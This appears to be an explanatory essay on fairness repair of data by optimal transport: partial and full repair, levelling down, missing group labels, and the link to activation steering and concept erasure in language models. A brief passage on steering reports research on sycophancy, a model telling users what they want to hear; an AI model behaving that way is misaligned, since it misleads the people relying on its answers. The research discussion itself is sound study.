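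More recent work has improved the computation more than the evidence. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), most fairness studies still test on one data set at a time, usually the income data, the German credit records or COMPAS, a set of American criminal records. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares ways of computing the barycentre on four data sets, including the income data and COMPAS. Most of the methods improved fairness. Those that build the barycentre from a finite set of points, as Montesuma and colleagues do, came closer to equal selection rates but lost accuracy. Those that train neural networks to do the transport kept more accuracy but left a gap between the groups. They may have kept more accuracy partly because their repair was incomplete, since the classifier can still use any difference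 that remains between the groups.

### The levelling-down objection

A repair can make groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in at least one respect, since it would make them equal to the blind.

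Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down in practice. In one of their examples, a cancer screening program misses more cancers in one group than in another. Its developers can close the measured gap by making the program miss more cancers in the second group, which makes nobody healthier. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but say that researchers rarely report the information needed to judge whether it is.

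Lending decisions based on the repaired German credit records have a balanced accuracy close to 50%. At 50%, reliable borrowers are no more likely to be approved than unreliable ones. A careful young borrower gains little from being treated like an equally careful older one if the lender's decisions are no better than chance for both.

The levelling-down objection is weaker in hiring when the number of jobs is fixed. In the test-score example, a cut-off of 600 originally passes 31% of women and almost no men. After the repair, it passes 5% of each group. But if the groups are the same size, the employer can fill as many jobs as before by lowering the cut-off to about 551. Some places then go to men instead of women. One can object to that redistribution, but it isn't levelling down, because some people are better off. The levelling-down objection is strongest where a good decision for one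 person takes nothing from another, as in medicine.

The usual philosophical reply to the levelling down objection is that equality is one value among several, so making everyone blind could be better in one respect and still terrible overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate. It is certainly incomplete for data repair, because the method enforces equality exactly and leaves someone else to notice what is lost.

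Others defend equal rates as a diagnostic tool. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses treating such criteria as checks for structural injustice between groups, so that a gap is a reason to investigate. This is a good defence of measuring the ratio of selection rates, but a much weaker defence of full repair, which removes the gap from the data whether or not anyone has investigated it.

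A more practical response is to require a minimum level for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines this minimum with equality, which rules out lowering the better-off group's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose minimum acceptable rates, so that developers have to improve results for the worse-off group. This answers the objection where better data or a better model can help one group without hurting the other. It cannot work when the number of jobs is fixed and the minimum is the better-off group's current hiring rate, because the worse-off group's rate can then rise only if the better-off group's rate falls.

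*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) lets the user choose how much weight to give equality between groups relative to how well each group does. It recommends giving equality more weight when no group is doing badly, or when the law requires similar outcomes, as with the four-fifths rule.

Equal selection rates can also do too little for disadvantaged groups. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) works out which selection policies would maximise social welfare when benefits to worse-off people count for more. Equal rates are best under some conditions. But under proportional fairness, a widely used standard for how much extra weight the worse-off should get, the best policy often selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than everyone else. Full repair cannot produce this higher rate, because any rule applied to fully repaired features selects every group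 at the same rate.

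## Partial repair: moving the groups part of the way

Full repair can destroy a classifier's accuracy, as it did on the German credit records. Feldman and colleagues therefore let Alice choose a partial repair, set by an amount λ (lambda) between 0, which changes nothing, and 1, which is full repair. In some cases, λ = 0.5 hides none of what the data reveal about sex, rather than the roughly half one might expect.

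### Three ways of going part of the way

Geometric repair averages a person's original and fully repaired values:

partly repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

In the earlier example, full repair changes a woman's score of 750 and a man's score of 500 to 625. With λ = 0.5, she gets 687.5 and he gets 562.5. Feldman and colleagues prove that geometric repair preserves rank within each group and moves each group exactly a fraction λ of its distance to the common distribution.

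Combinatorial repair moves a value part of the way along an ordered list of existing values. Suppose the recorded years of education are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, and full repair would turn an 8 into a 16, four places up the list. A half repair moves the 8 up two places, to 10, whereas geometric repair would give 12, the number halfway between 8 and 16.

Feldman and colleagues ran their experiments this way, but their formal definition uses a shorter list containing only each group's value at the person's own rank. With two groups, the list has only two entries, so there is no value between them to move to.

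With more groups, the formal version can reverse the order of people within a group. Suppose there are five groups and λ is 0.5. One person scores 50, and people at the same rank in the other groups score 10, 20, 30 and 40. The median is in third place, so this person moves halfway there, from fifth place to fourth, and receives 40. The next person up in the same group scores 51, and the other groups' scores at that rank are 10, 20, 30 and 60. This person is in fourth place, and halfway to third is 3.5, which rounds down to third. They therefore receive 30, less than the person who scored 50.

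Feldman and colleagues accept this defect because they believe it doesn't affect fairness, but they don't prove that combinatorial repair is fair. They only conjecture that the level of fairness it guarantees is a monotone function of λ, meaning that it never reverses direction. Even if the conjecture were proved, it would guarantee little, because such a function could stay at zero until λ was almost 1.

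Del Barrio and colleagues proposed random repair, which independently gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. Random repair doesn't preserve rank either. If the woman who scored 750 receives her repaired score of 625 and a woman who scored 700 keeps her original score, the first woman falls behind the second.

In Feldman and colleagues' experiments, combinatorial and geometric repair gave similar results. Both could bring every data set above the 80% threshold, although some partial repairs overshot and favoured the minority. In the income data, with one type of classifier, further repair kept improving the ratio of selection rates even after Bob's BER had reached 0.5. The more likely explanation is that the partial repairs had left information about sex that Bob's predictor failed to find. Feldman and colleagues explain that the BER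 cannot go any higher, but if no predictor could beat 0.5, the ratio would already have been 1.

### A repair that hides nothing until the end

Del Barrio and colleagues give an example in which geometric repair fails almost completely. One group's values are uniformly distributed on [K, K+1] and the other's on [−K−1, −K]. If the groups are the same size, their common distribution is uniform on [−½, ½].

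Each group must slide a distance of K + ½ to get there, and geometric repair slides it λ times that far. The gap between the groups is 2K at the start, and the repair reduces it by λ(2K + 1). The groups therefore stay apart until λ exceeds 2K/(2K + 1), and

total variation distance = the smaller of 1 and (1 − λ)(2K + 1)

If K is 9.5, the groups start to overlap only when λ exceeds 0.95. At λ = 0.9, the first group lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between −1.5 and −0.5. The repair has removed 90% of the distance, but a rule that hires everyone above 0 still hires the whole first group and nobody from the second. The lowest possible BER is 0, as it was before the repair. It rises to 0.3 at λ = 0.98 and reaches 0.5 only at λ = 1.

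This happens because geometric repair shrinks the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far values must move to turn one distribution into the other, while predictability depends on the total variation distance, which measures how little the distributions overlap. Repair pairs each member of one group with a member of the other and brings their values closer together, but the two values coincide only at λ = 1. Del Barrio and colleagues' general bound on the total variation distance after geometric repair therefore doesn't contain λ.

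Geometric repair works more gradually when the groups already overlap before the repair. Suppose both groups have normal distributions with the same spread. If their averages are one standard deviation apart, a half repair raises the lowest possible BER from 0.31 to 0.40. If the averages are six standard deviations apart, the same repair raises it only from 0.001 to 0.07.

Del Barrio and colleagues report a more encouraging result in their paper on the central limit theorem. They applied geometric repair to the features in the income data, then measured the Wasserstein distance between a logistic regression's scores for women and for men. The ratio of selection rates reached 0.8 once the squared distance fell below 0.00225, and the BER rose as the distance fell. They conclude that controlling the Wasserstein distance also controls disparate impact. This held for one classifier's scores on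 one data set, but the uniform example shows that it cannot hold in general.

### What random repair guarantees and what it costs

With probability λ, random repair gives a person from either group a value drawn from the same common distribution, so the groups can differ only in the remaining cases. Del Barrio and colleagues use this to prove that the total variation distance between the groups is at most 1 − λ, so the lowest possible BER is at least λ/2. In the uniform example with λ = 0.9, the BER is 0.45 under random repair and 0 under geometric repair.

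Even so, guaranteeing the 80% rule can require a large λ. Del Barrio and colleagues also show that the ratio stays above 0.8 if the total variation distance is no more than a quarter of the disadvantaged group's selection rate. If the groups don't overlap before repair, this guarantee requires λ = 0.9 for a rule that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group and λ = 0.975 for one that selects 10%.

The drawback is that each person's treatment depends on chance. Two women who both scored 750 may end up with 625 and 750, though neither did anything to deserve the difference. A cut-off of 700 would then pass only one of them.

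Random repair also concentrates the remaining information in a few people. In the uniform example, anyone left unrepaired keeps a value that reveals their group with certainty. A λ of 0.9 therefore hides group membership for 90% of people and reveals it for the other 10%, but the BER looks reassuring because it averages over both sets of people.

### The comparison on income data

Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two repairs on the income data, using the classifiers they had trained on unrepaired records. They looked for the λ at which the confidence interval for the ratio of women's to men's selection rates reached 0.8. For the random repair, they averaged results over 100 runs. The table also includes results for no repair and for full repair with split records.

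| Repair | Logistic regression: λ | Logistic regression: error | Random forest: λ | Random forest: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.6% | 0 | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.30 | 20.7% | 0.50 | 19.3% |
| Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% | 0.50 | 20.8% |
| Full, records split | 1 | 20.8% | 1 | 20.5% |

Random repair had lower error than geometric repair with both classifiers, and with logistic regression it also needed a much smaller λ. But with the random forest, geometric repair achieved better ratios at larger values of λ.

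Geometric repair did surprisingly badly. At the 0.8 level it made more errors than full repair, so by choosing it Alice would have lost both some fairness and some accuracy. The comparison may favour the other two methods, because both use split records, which had already given more accurate results than averaged ones.

For a fixed classifier, the error under random repair should be a weighted average of its errors on the original and the fully repaired data. This average is 20.7% for the logistic regression at λ = 0.3, which matches the reported error. For the forest at λ = 0.5, it is 18.6%, below the reported 19.3%, perhaps because the calculation counted some split records more than once.

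### Repairing a model's scores

An employer can also leave the features unchanged and repair the model's output. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that score each person between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of success. The employer selects everyone above some threshold. Employers often adjust the threshold later, and a model that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

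Their method applies geometric repair to the score instead of the features. The new score is (1 − λ) times the old score plus λ times the score after full repair to the barycentre. The method still requires each person's group label.

They measure the result by averaging the gap between the groups' selection rates over every threshold from 0 to 1. A model has distributional parity when this average is zero. If two groups' scores average 0.6 and 0.7 and have the same spread, the average gap is 10 percentage points, and a half repair reduces it to 5.

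Geometric repair reduces the average gap in selection rates to exactly 1 − λ times its original size. This is because the average gap equals a Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, in the version that uses the distance moved rather than its square. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also prove that no other method could achieve the same reduction while changing the scores less on average. However, staying close to the original model's scores does not ensure accuracy, because the original model may itself be inaccurate.

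The gap at a particular threshold can still be large when the average gap is small. If the uniform example with K = 9.5 is rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, a repair of λ = 0.9 cuts the average gap from 95 points to under 10, but a threshold of 0.5 still selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Only full repair guarantees equal selection rates at every threshold.

The method can also target other measures, such as the true positive rate, which is the share of successful people whom the model selects. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that the average gap is a convex function of λ, so a search cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally best. In one experiment, the best λ was about 0.73 for true positive rates and about 0.75 when they also counted false positive rates. Full repair moves the groups too far on these measures, presumably because successful people in the two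 groups differ less than the groups as a whole.

On income data with race as the protected attribute, score repair at its best λ cut the average gap in true positive rates from 21.9 points to 2.5, and the gap at the worst threshold from 43.0 to 6.8. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random successful person above a random unsuccessful one, fell only from 0.834 to 0.816. Feldman and colleagues' repair of the features, also at its best λ, left an average gap of 4.2 points and a gap of 10.6 at the worst threshold.

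With sex as the protected attribute, both methods reduced the average gap in true positive rates to 1.4 points, but repairing the features lowered the AUC to 0.769, while score repair kept it at 0.882. But when the gap also included false positive rates, repairing the features reduced the average from 3.5 points to 2.6, and score repair reduced it only to 3.2.

### Steering strength is a weaker control than λ

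Steering strength, the multiple of the vector that researchers add, resembles a repair amount, but a moderate strength can change a model's average behaviour while leaving the concept as easy to read from its representations as before.

Suppose that, along the honesty direction, activations for lies average −3 and those for honest answers average +3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 3 to everything moves the averages to 0 and 6. If the later layers treat anything above 0 as honest, they now treat half the lies as honest. But a new probe with its boundary at 3 would have the same error rate as before, about 1 in 700. By contrast, geometric repair at λ = 0.5 would raise the error rate to 7%, because it moves the two groups towards each other.

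Scaling activations down along the direction doesn't hide the concept either, unless the scale factor is zero. Halving them halves the distance between the groups but also the spread within each group. Both edits are invertible, meaning the original activation can be recovered from the edited one. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) notes that invertible linear maps preserve information and all linear scores, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls erasure "inherently a non-invertible operation".

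Experiments confirm that steering can change behaviour gradually. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steered a Llama model at seven strengths from −12 to +12, where 12 is about the length of a typical activation at the steered layer. The share of 50 replies that judges labelled as derailed rose at every step, from 0% to 86%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works best when the two groups of activations are well separated, because adding the same vector to each activation can then move most of them across the boundary. Concepts with well-separated groups are also the easiest for a probe to detect, and a partial repair hides them least.

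Unlike λ, steering strength has no value that corresponds to full repair. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analysed a simplified language model and tested the predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier, so a range of strengths can be useful before the output collapses onto a few tokens. Increasing the strength beyond that range damages the model without making the two groups of activations alike.

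Some researchers use a probe to set the strength of an edit. *ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from an image-generating model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features. It suppresses a concept's features until a probe detects the concept in no more than 5% of the image patches where it did before, or until the suppression reaches a fixed limit. But the probe was trained on unedited activations, so a new probe trained on the edited ones might still detect the concept. *ESSI* also warns that later parts of the model can restore the concept, so it checks the generated images too.

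Stronger suppression can distort activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of published erasure methods that also suppress autoencoder features. At the median strength, between 44.7% and 100% of activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder. Weaker settings left some of the concept in place.

Conversely, a property can be readable from a model's representations but hard to control. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect one kind of failure on medical questions with over 80% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction hardly helped. At a strength of 1.5, the model's accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and at 3.0 it fell by 3.8 points. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports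 a similar mismatch for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. At the setting where judges rated the replies most sycophantic, a numerical measure of the steering effect turned negative.

The effect of steering also depends on which layers are edited. When *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer, probes detected the effect at that layer but not a few layers later, and the model's behaviour didn't change. When it steered a range of layers, the effect reached the output. To compare steering strength with λ, researchers would therefore have to train new probes at each strength, both at the edited layer and at the layers after it.

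## Two assumptions of repair: known groups and unjustified differences

Classical repair, full or partial, assumes that the repairer knows which group each person belongs to and that the difference between the groups is unjustified. Either assumption can be false, and no amount of data can show whether the second is true.

### When the group label is missing or wrong

A group-aware map uses a separate formula for each group, so the repairer needs the group label of every person whose record the map changes, including people who apply years after it was fitted. In the SAT example, a repairer who saw a score of 500 without a group label could not tell whether to replace it with 437.5 or 625.

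Group labels are often unavailable. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) points out that American rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, except where they need the answers to test compliance. France does not collect race or ethnicity even in its census. Where a bank is allowed to ask, most customers might not answer, and some groups might answer less often than others.

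Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, reduce the number of group labels needed to design a repair, but not the number needed to apply it. They start with a small "research" set of people who have declared their group, for example in a voluntary survey, and a much larger archive. From the research set they estimate each group's distribution of each feature on a grid of values, find the barycentre halfway between the groups, and compute a transport plan from each group to it. To repair an archived value, they move it at random to one of the two nearest grid points, favouring the nearer, and then draw the new value at random from the destinations in the group's plan for that point. Because each group has its own plan, every archived record still needs a label. They assume that the labels exist or that someone can estimate them "with low error", and leave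 unlabelled archives to future work.

In a simulation with 500 labelled and 5,000 archived records, the repair removed about 99% of the measured difference between the groups in the research set and about 93% in the archive. Langbridge and colleagues also repaired age and weekly hours in the income data to reduce differences between men and women, using 10,000 research records and 35,222 archived ones. In the archive, the repair removed 72% of the difference in hours but only 43% of the difference in age.

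One could guess the missing labels from the other features. Suppose again that women average 60 and men 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and that repair adds 5 points to women's scores and subtracts 5 from men's. If 20% of the guesses in each group are wrong, women gain an average of only 3 points and men lose 3, so 4 points of the 10-point gap remain. In this example, an error rate of e in both groups leaves a fraction 2e of the gap.

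If the repairer has only the score to guess from and labels everyone below 65 a woman, 31% of the guesses are wrong and about 6 points of the gap remain. The guesses also change the order of the applicants. Someone who scored 64 rises to 69, and someone who scored 66 drops to 61.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, confirm that guessing the group and then applying a group-aware map generally fails to equalise predictions. They also describe the best predictor that does without labels when in use. It needs two numbers for each person. One is the ordinary prediction, and the other measures how far the person's features point to one group:

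Δ = P(woman | features) ÷ share of women − P(man | features) ÷ share of men

If the groups are equal in size and someone's features make them 80% likely to be a woman, Δ is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. To achieve exact parity, the method pairs people who have a positive Δ with people who have a negative Δ and gives both members of a pair the same prediction. Each person's prediction changes in proportion to the size of their Δ. For example, if one person has a prediction of 50 and a Δ of 1.5, and their partner has a prediction of 70 and a Δ of −0.5, the first prediction rises by 15 and the second falls by 5, so both become 65.

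The method therefore makes the largest changes to the data of people whose features reveal their group most clearly. A woman whose record resembles a typical man's receives the correction meant for men. In tests on law students' grades and on crime rates in American communities, with race as the protected attribute, its results were close to those of methods that use the true group labels. But it still needs training data with group labels, and it effectively infers each person's group.

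### One map for everyone

A single map applies the same formula to every case. If that formula is one-to-one, it hides nothing, because Bob can reverse it just as he could reverse an invertible steering edit. A group-aware map avoids this by sending a woman and a man with different scores to the same value. To hide anything, a single map has to merge or randomly mix different values, regardless of who has them.

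Zhou and Mareček choose random mixing. They need no individual labels, only each group's distribution in the wider population, perhaps from a census. They assume that the data to be repaired are an unbiased sample of that population, but a bank's customers may well not be.

Their smallest example has six people and a feature with two values. In one group, one person has the first value and two have the second. In the other group, two have the first value and one has the second. Splitting every record equally between two new values makes the groups identical, but it also makes the feature useless because everyone ends up with the same mixture.

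The loss can also be severe with more values. In the earlier table of test results, low scores were more common among women, high scores were more common among men, and middle scores were equally common in both groups. For full repair, Zhou and Mareček's condition requires low and high scorers to receive the same mixture of new values. An employer could still distinguish middle scorers from everyone else, but could not tell the best applicants from the worst. A group-aware map could have kept people in order within each group.

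Karvonen and Marks's edit shifts every activation to the midpoint along one direction, whatever the person's group. LEACE, a common method of concept erasure, also uses a single map for all groups. Both can therefore run on text about people whose group nobody has recorded.

### Drift and hidden subgroups

A map can also go out of date. Suppose women's average rises from 60 to 66 after an employer has fitted the repair, while men's stays at 70. Adding 5 points for women and subtracting 5 for men then gives averages of 71 and 65, which turns a 4-point gap in men's favour into a 6-point gap in women's favour.

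Langbridge and colleagues assume that the archive and the research set come from the same unchanging population. That assumption looks doubtful for the income data, because the measured difference between women and men before repair was only about half as large in the archive as in the research set. They take this as a sign of drift, although noise in the estimates could also contribute. Refitting the map more often would help, but each refit needs newly labelled people.

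Group labels can be correct but too coarse. Suppose 20% of Black women, 80% of white women, 80% of Black men and 20% of white men hold a certificate, and the four groups are equal in size. Half of each sex and half of each race then hold it, so repairing the certificate column for sex alone or race alone changes nothing. But an employer who requires the certificate will still accept white women at four times the rate of Black women.

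Repairing all four groups together solves this, but each additional attribute divides the data further. Three yes-or-no attributes give 8 subgroups, and ten give 1,024. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) warn that repairs for small subgroups are poorly learned, and that disadvantaged people are often scarce in the data because institutions used to exclude them. They propose collecting labelled data on people from each subgroup until another observation hardly changes the estimate of its distribution. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and the rule requires 200 of its members, a random sample has to include about 10,000 people. A firm that has only its old records cannot use this remedy.

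### When the difference is relevant

Suppose nobody can do a certain job without at least five years of experience. Five women have 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 years, and five men have 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Full repair adds one year to each woman's record and subtracts one from each man's.

| Repaired years | Woman's real years | Man's real years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
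| 8 | 7 | 9 |

Before the repair, the rule "at least five years" classified all ten people correctly. Afterwards, a record of four or five years can belong to a woman who cannot do the job or to a man who can. Any rule that uses only the repaired years and gives everyone with the same record the same decision must misclassify at least two people.

Whether the original rule was unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates for the groups, and full repair enforces it. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the people who would succeed (equal true positive rates). The original rule selects three of the five women and all five men, which violates demographic parity, but it satisfies equal opportunity because it selects every qualified person. After the repair, a cut-off of six years selects three people from each group, which satisfies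 demographic parity. It violates equal opportunity because it selects all three qualified women but only three of the five qualified men.

Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because someone has to decide who counts as qualified. If the only evidence is the past decisions of biased managers, a classifier can meet the formal criterion and still repeat their bias.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's program to study how such bias gets into a model. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then added an artificial bonus to men's scores and subtracted the same amount from women's. They trained models on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) of the application documents. Even without the gender field, a model could tell men's applications from women's almost perfectly,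 with an AUC of 99.6%. Rewriting an application's gender cues changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average. By their formula, a model trained on the altered scores therefore picks up about 91% of the artificial gap.

Isley and colleagues object to removing gender from the embeddings because this produces demographic parity and can penalise qualified applicants. They also found a gender difference unrelated to biased scores. A model trained on the original scores rated applications an average of 0.64 points (± 0.56) lower with male cues than with female ones, on a scale from 4 to 20. They suggest that the embeddings had missed something relevant to admission, such as public service, and that gender acted as a proxy for it. Models with broader information about applicants showed almost no such bias. In cases like this, recording the missing feature is a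 better remedy than erasing gender.

Isley and colleagues propose choosing which information to keep instead of which to remove. Experts define hundreds of criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and a language model scores each application on them. Models trained on these scores reduced group disparities and selected better cohorts, although the study measured quality by the admissions officers' own scores.

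### Repair within strata and along causal paths

A compromise is to repair only the differences that remain between people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Langbridge and colleagues do this with education. They repair the features of people with and without a college education separately, so that the features are independent of the protected attribute at each level.

Suppose 30% of women and 60% of men have degrees. On some score, women average 70 if they are graduates and 50 if they are not, while men average 74 and 54. The overall averages are 56 for women and 66 for men. Repair within each education level moves the average to 72 for all graduates and 52 for all non-graduates, which gives overall averages of 58 for women and 64 for men. This removes the 4-point difference within each level, and the remaining 6-point gap comes entirely from education. If an employer then hires only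 graduates, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold. The paper calls its condition sufficient for parity in selection rates, but it guarantees parity only within each level.

The justification for this kind of repair is causal. Langbridge and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from the protected attribute to education, from education to the other features, and directly from the protected attribute to those features. They call the effect of the direct arrow "AI unfairness" and unequal access to education "societal unfairness". Their repair removes the direct arrow and leaves the other two. They describe discrimination based on the protected attribute as illegal and differences that arise through an unprotected attribute as explainable.

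Someone has to decide which attributes belong in the second category, because the data don't determine this. Langbridge and colleagues write that the racial gap in education is "not something (regrettably) that is our business to repair". Yet one of their opening examples of discrimination is the American case *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the disparity came from schooling. The employer's tests were set to the standard of typical high-school graduates, and Black candidates were much less likely to have a diploma. White candidates were almost ten times as likely to be considered for promotion. Repairing the data separately within each level of schooling would have left the effect of the diploma in place.

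### Distributions that are already fair

Sharma and colleagues require only the best classifiers to be fair, not every possible one. They call a distribution ideal if the classifier with the lowest average cost satisfies a chosen fairness criterion exactly, whatever the relative costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting someone. On such data, an employer can be fair without giving up accuracy.

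They work out what this means for a single feature that is normally distributed among the successes and among the failures in each group. For equal opportunity, three quantities must be the same in both groups:

(μ_S − μ_F) ÷ σ_S

σ_S ÷ σ_F

n_S ÷ n_F

Here μ is an average, σ a standard deviation and n a number of people, with S for successes and F for failures. In words, the feature must separate successes from failures equally well in both groups, the relative spreads must match, and the groups must have the same success rate. When all three conditions hold, the best classifier also satisfies demographic parity. (The paper states that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, but a group in which lower values predict success would also qualify if the separation were equally large.)

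A distribution can be ideal even if the groups' averages differ. Suppose half of each group succeeds. Successful women score 70 on average and unsuccessful women 60, while the men's averages are 50 and 40, and the standard deviation within each of these four subgroups is 10. The best classifier uses a cut-off of 65 for women and 45 for men, and it accepts 69% of the successful people in each group. The distribution is therefore already ideal, but matching the groups' means would still remove the 20-point gap between them.

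Suppose the men's averages are 80 and 50 instead. Both groups average 65, so mean matching changes nothing. But the best classifier accepts 69% of successful women and 93% of successful men, because the score is much more informative about men.

The guarantee depends on a classifier that uses each person's group membership, and this use may be unlawful. In the ideal example, applying a single cut-off of 55 to everyone would accept 81% of women and 19% of men. The third condition also reintroduces the assumption that the difference should not exist. If women and men really succeed at different rates, no change to the feature can make the distribution ideal. In their language-model experiment, Sharma and colleagues weight cases until the rates match.

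The nearest ideal distribution is the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. One version of the method changes only the disadvantaged group. It makes that group's successes and failures a scaled copy of the other group's, choosing the scale and position that change the data least. This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently, and with one feature there is an exact formula. The other version changes all four subgroups. This makes the problem non-convex, so with one feature the method searches through many possible values of the scale.

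In simulations, the second version often stayed closer to the original data than mean matching did. When the original distribution was already fair, it changed mainly the spreads, while mean matching moved the disadvantaged group unnecessarily. In some simulations, it reached perfect fairness and accuracy on the changed data. But the method moves successes and failures separately, which can make them easier to distinguish. An employer cannot do this for new applicants, because their success is not yet known.

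Sharma and colleagues also claim that when a classifier is best for the ideal distribution but is used on the original data, its gap in true positive rates is at most the square root of eight times the divergence. The proof treats a rate within one subgroup as if it were a rate in the whole population, so the bound can fail when the disadvantaged group is small. Suppose that group is 2% of the population and its scores are unrelated to success, while in the other group the scores of successes and failures are one standard deviation apart. If half of each group succeeds and only the small group changes, the bound is about 13 percentage points, but the actual gap is 19.

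### Two tests on language models

Sharma and colleagues ran a test on real representations using Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by profession and gender. They took each biography's representation from the language model Llama-2 7B and trained a classifier to predict the profession. For each combination of profession and gender, they estimated the average and variance of the representations, treating their entries as uncorrelated. They then calculated targets for an ideal distribution and fitted a map that reaches these targets by shifting and rescaling each entry.

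The comparison included LEACE and a method that matches the averages and covariances of the two genders. All the methods predicted the profession correctly about 77% to 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' method reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men for every profession, and for many professions it did at least as well as the other two. But its maps depend on both gender and profession, so they can prepare training data but cannot be applied to a new biography whose profession is unknown.

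The second experiment steered a Llama 3 model towards joy while it wrote angry film reviews. Comedies and horror films served as the groups, and the aim was to make steering work equally well for both. The researchers trained 50 classifiers to separate joyful from angry reviews, each on a different random sample, and used the classifiers' weights to estimate a distribution of steering vectors for each genre. Another language model rated the joy in the resulting reviews from 0 to 10.

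Steering worked less well on horror reviews, so the researchers moved the horror vectors towards the ideal distribution. A moderate move increased the joy in those reviews, but a larger one made the steering less effective. The theory does not predict how far to move the vectors, because it concerns the decisions of an optimal classifier and this experiment measured the tone of generated text.

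## Steering activations as a form of transport

The honesty vector in the earlier example is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, so adding it to a model's activations is difference-in-means steering. Researchers used this method for some time without a theory of why it worked. Optimal transport provides one, because if the two sets of activations differ only in their averages, adding the vector turns one set into the other while moving the activations as little as possible.

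### Why a single vector can be the cheapest map

Let X be an activation from toxic text, the source, and Y an activation from non-toxic text, the target. A transport plan pairs each X with a Y, and its cost is the average squared distance between them. This cost has two parts:

average of ‖Y − X‖² = ‖m_Y − m_X‖² + average of ‖(Y − X) − (m_Y − m_X)‖²

Here m_X and m_Y are the average activations, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first part is the same for every plan. The second part measures how much the individual movements differ from their average, and is never negative. Adding m_Y − m_X to every activation moves them all by the same vector, which makes the second part zero and the total as small as possible.

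The shift must also produce the target distribution. Adding a constant vector changes the average but not the shape, so this requires both sets of activations to have the same shape already. For Gaussian distributions, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, the same shape means equal covariance matrices. Each entry of the activation then has the same spread in both sets, and each pair of entries varies together in the same way.

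If the covariances differ, the optimal map between two Gaussians also stretches or squeezes the activations:

T(x) = m_Y + A(x − m_X)

A = Σ_X^(−1/2) (Σ_X^(1/2) Σ_Y Σ_X^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_X^(−1/2)

Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices, and the exponents stand for matrix square roots and their inverses. When the two matrices are equal, A leaves vectors unchanged and T becomes the plain shift. With a single entry, A is just the ratio of the standard deviations:

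T(x) = m_Y + (σ_Y ÷ σ_X) × (x − m_X)

The repair of the SAT scores used the same formula, with the barycentre as the target.

Suppose one entry of the activation vector has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on toxic text, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on non-toxic text. The plain shift subtracts 3 from every value. A toxic value of 8, two standard deviations above its mean, becomes 5, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. The network's later layers will rarely have processed such a value. The full map also halves the distance from the mean, so 8 becomes 3, which is two standard deviations above the non-toxic mean.

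### Moving one group onto the other

*Representation Surgery* derives both maps without assuming that activations are Gaussian. It finds the affine map (one that multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a vector) that changes the source activations least. This map is the difference-in-means shift if only the averages must match, and the Gaussian formula above if the covariances must match too. When the activations are not Gaussian, the second map still matches averages and covariances, but the distributions may differ in other ways.

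Fairness repair usually moves every group to a barycentre between them, whereas these maps move the source onto the target and leave the target alone. With two groups of equal size, this doubles the average squared movement. Moving only the source makes sense for toxicity, because a point halfway between toxic and non-toxic is still partly toxic. *Representation Surgery* also warns against simply erasing the concept, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from other text might produce more toxic text. The later layers also already handle non-toxic activations well, which may not be true of a barycentre.

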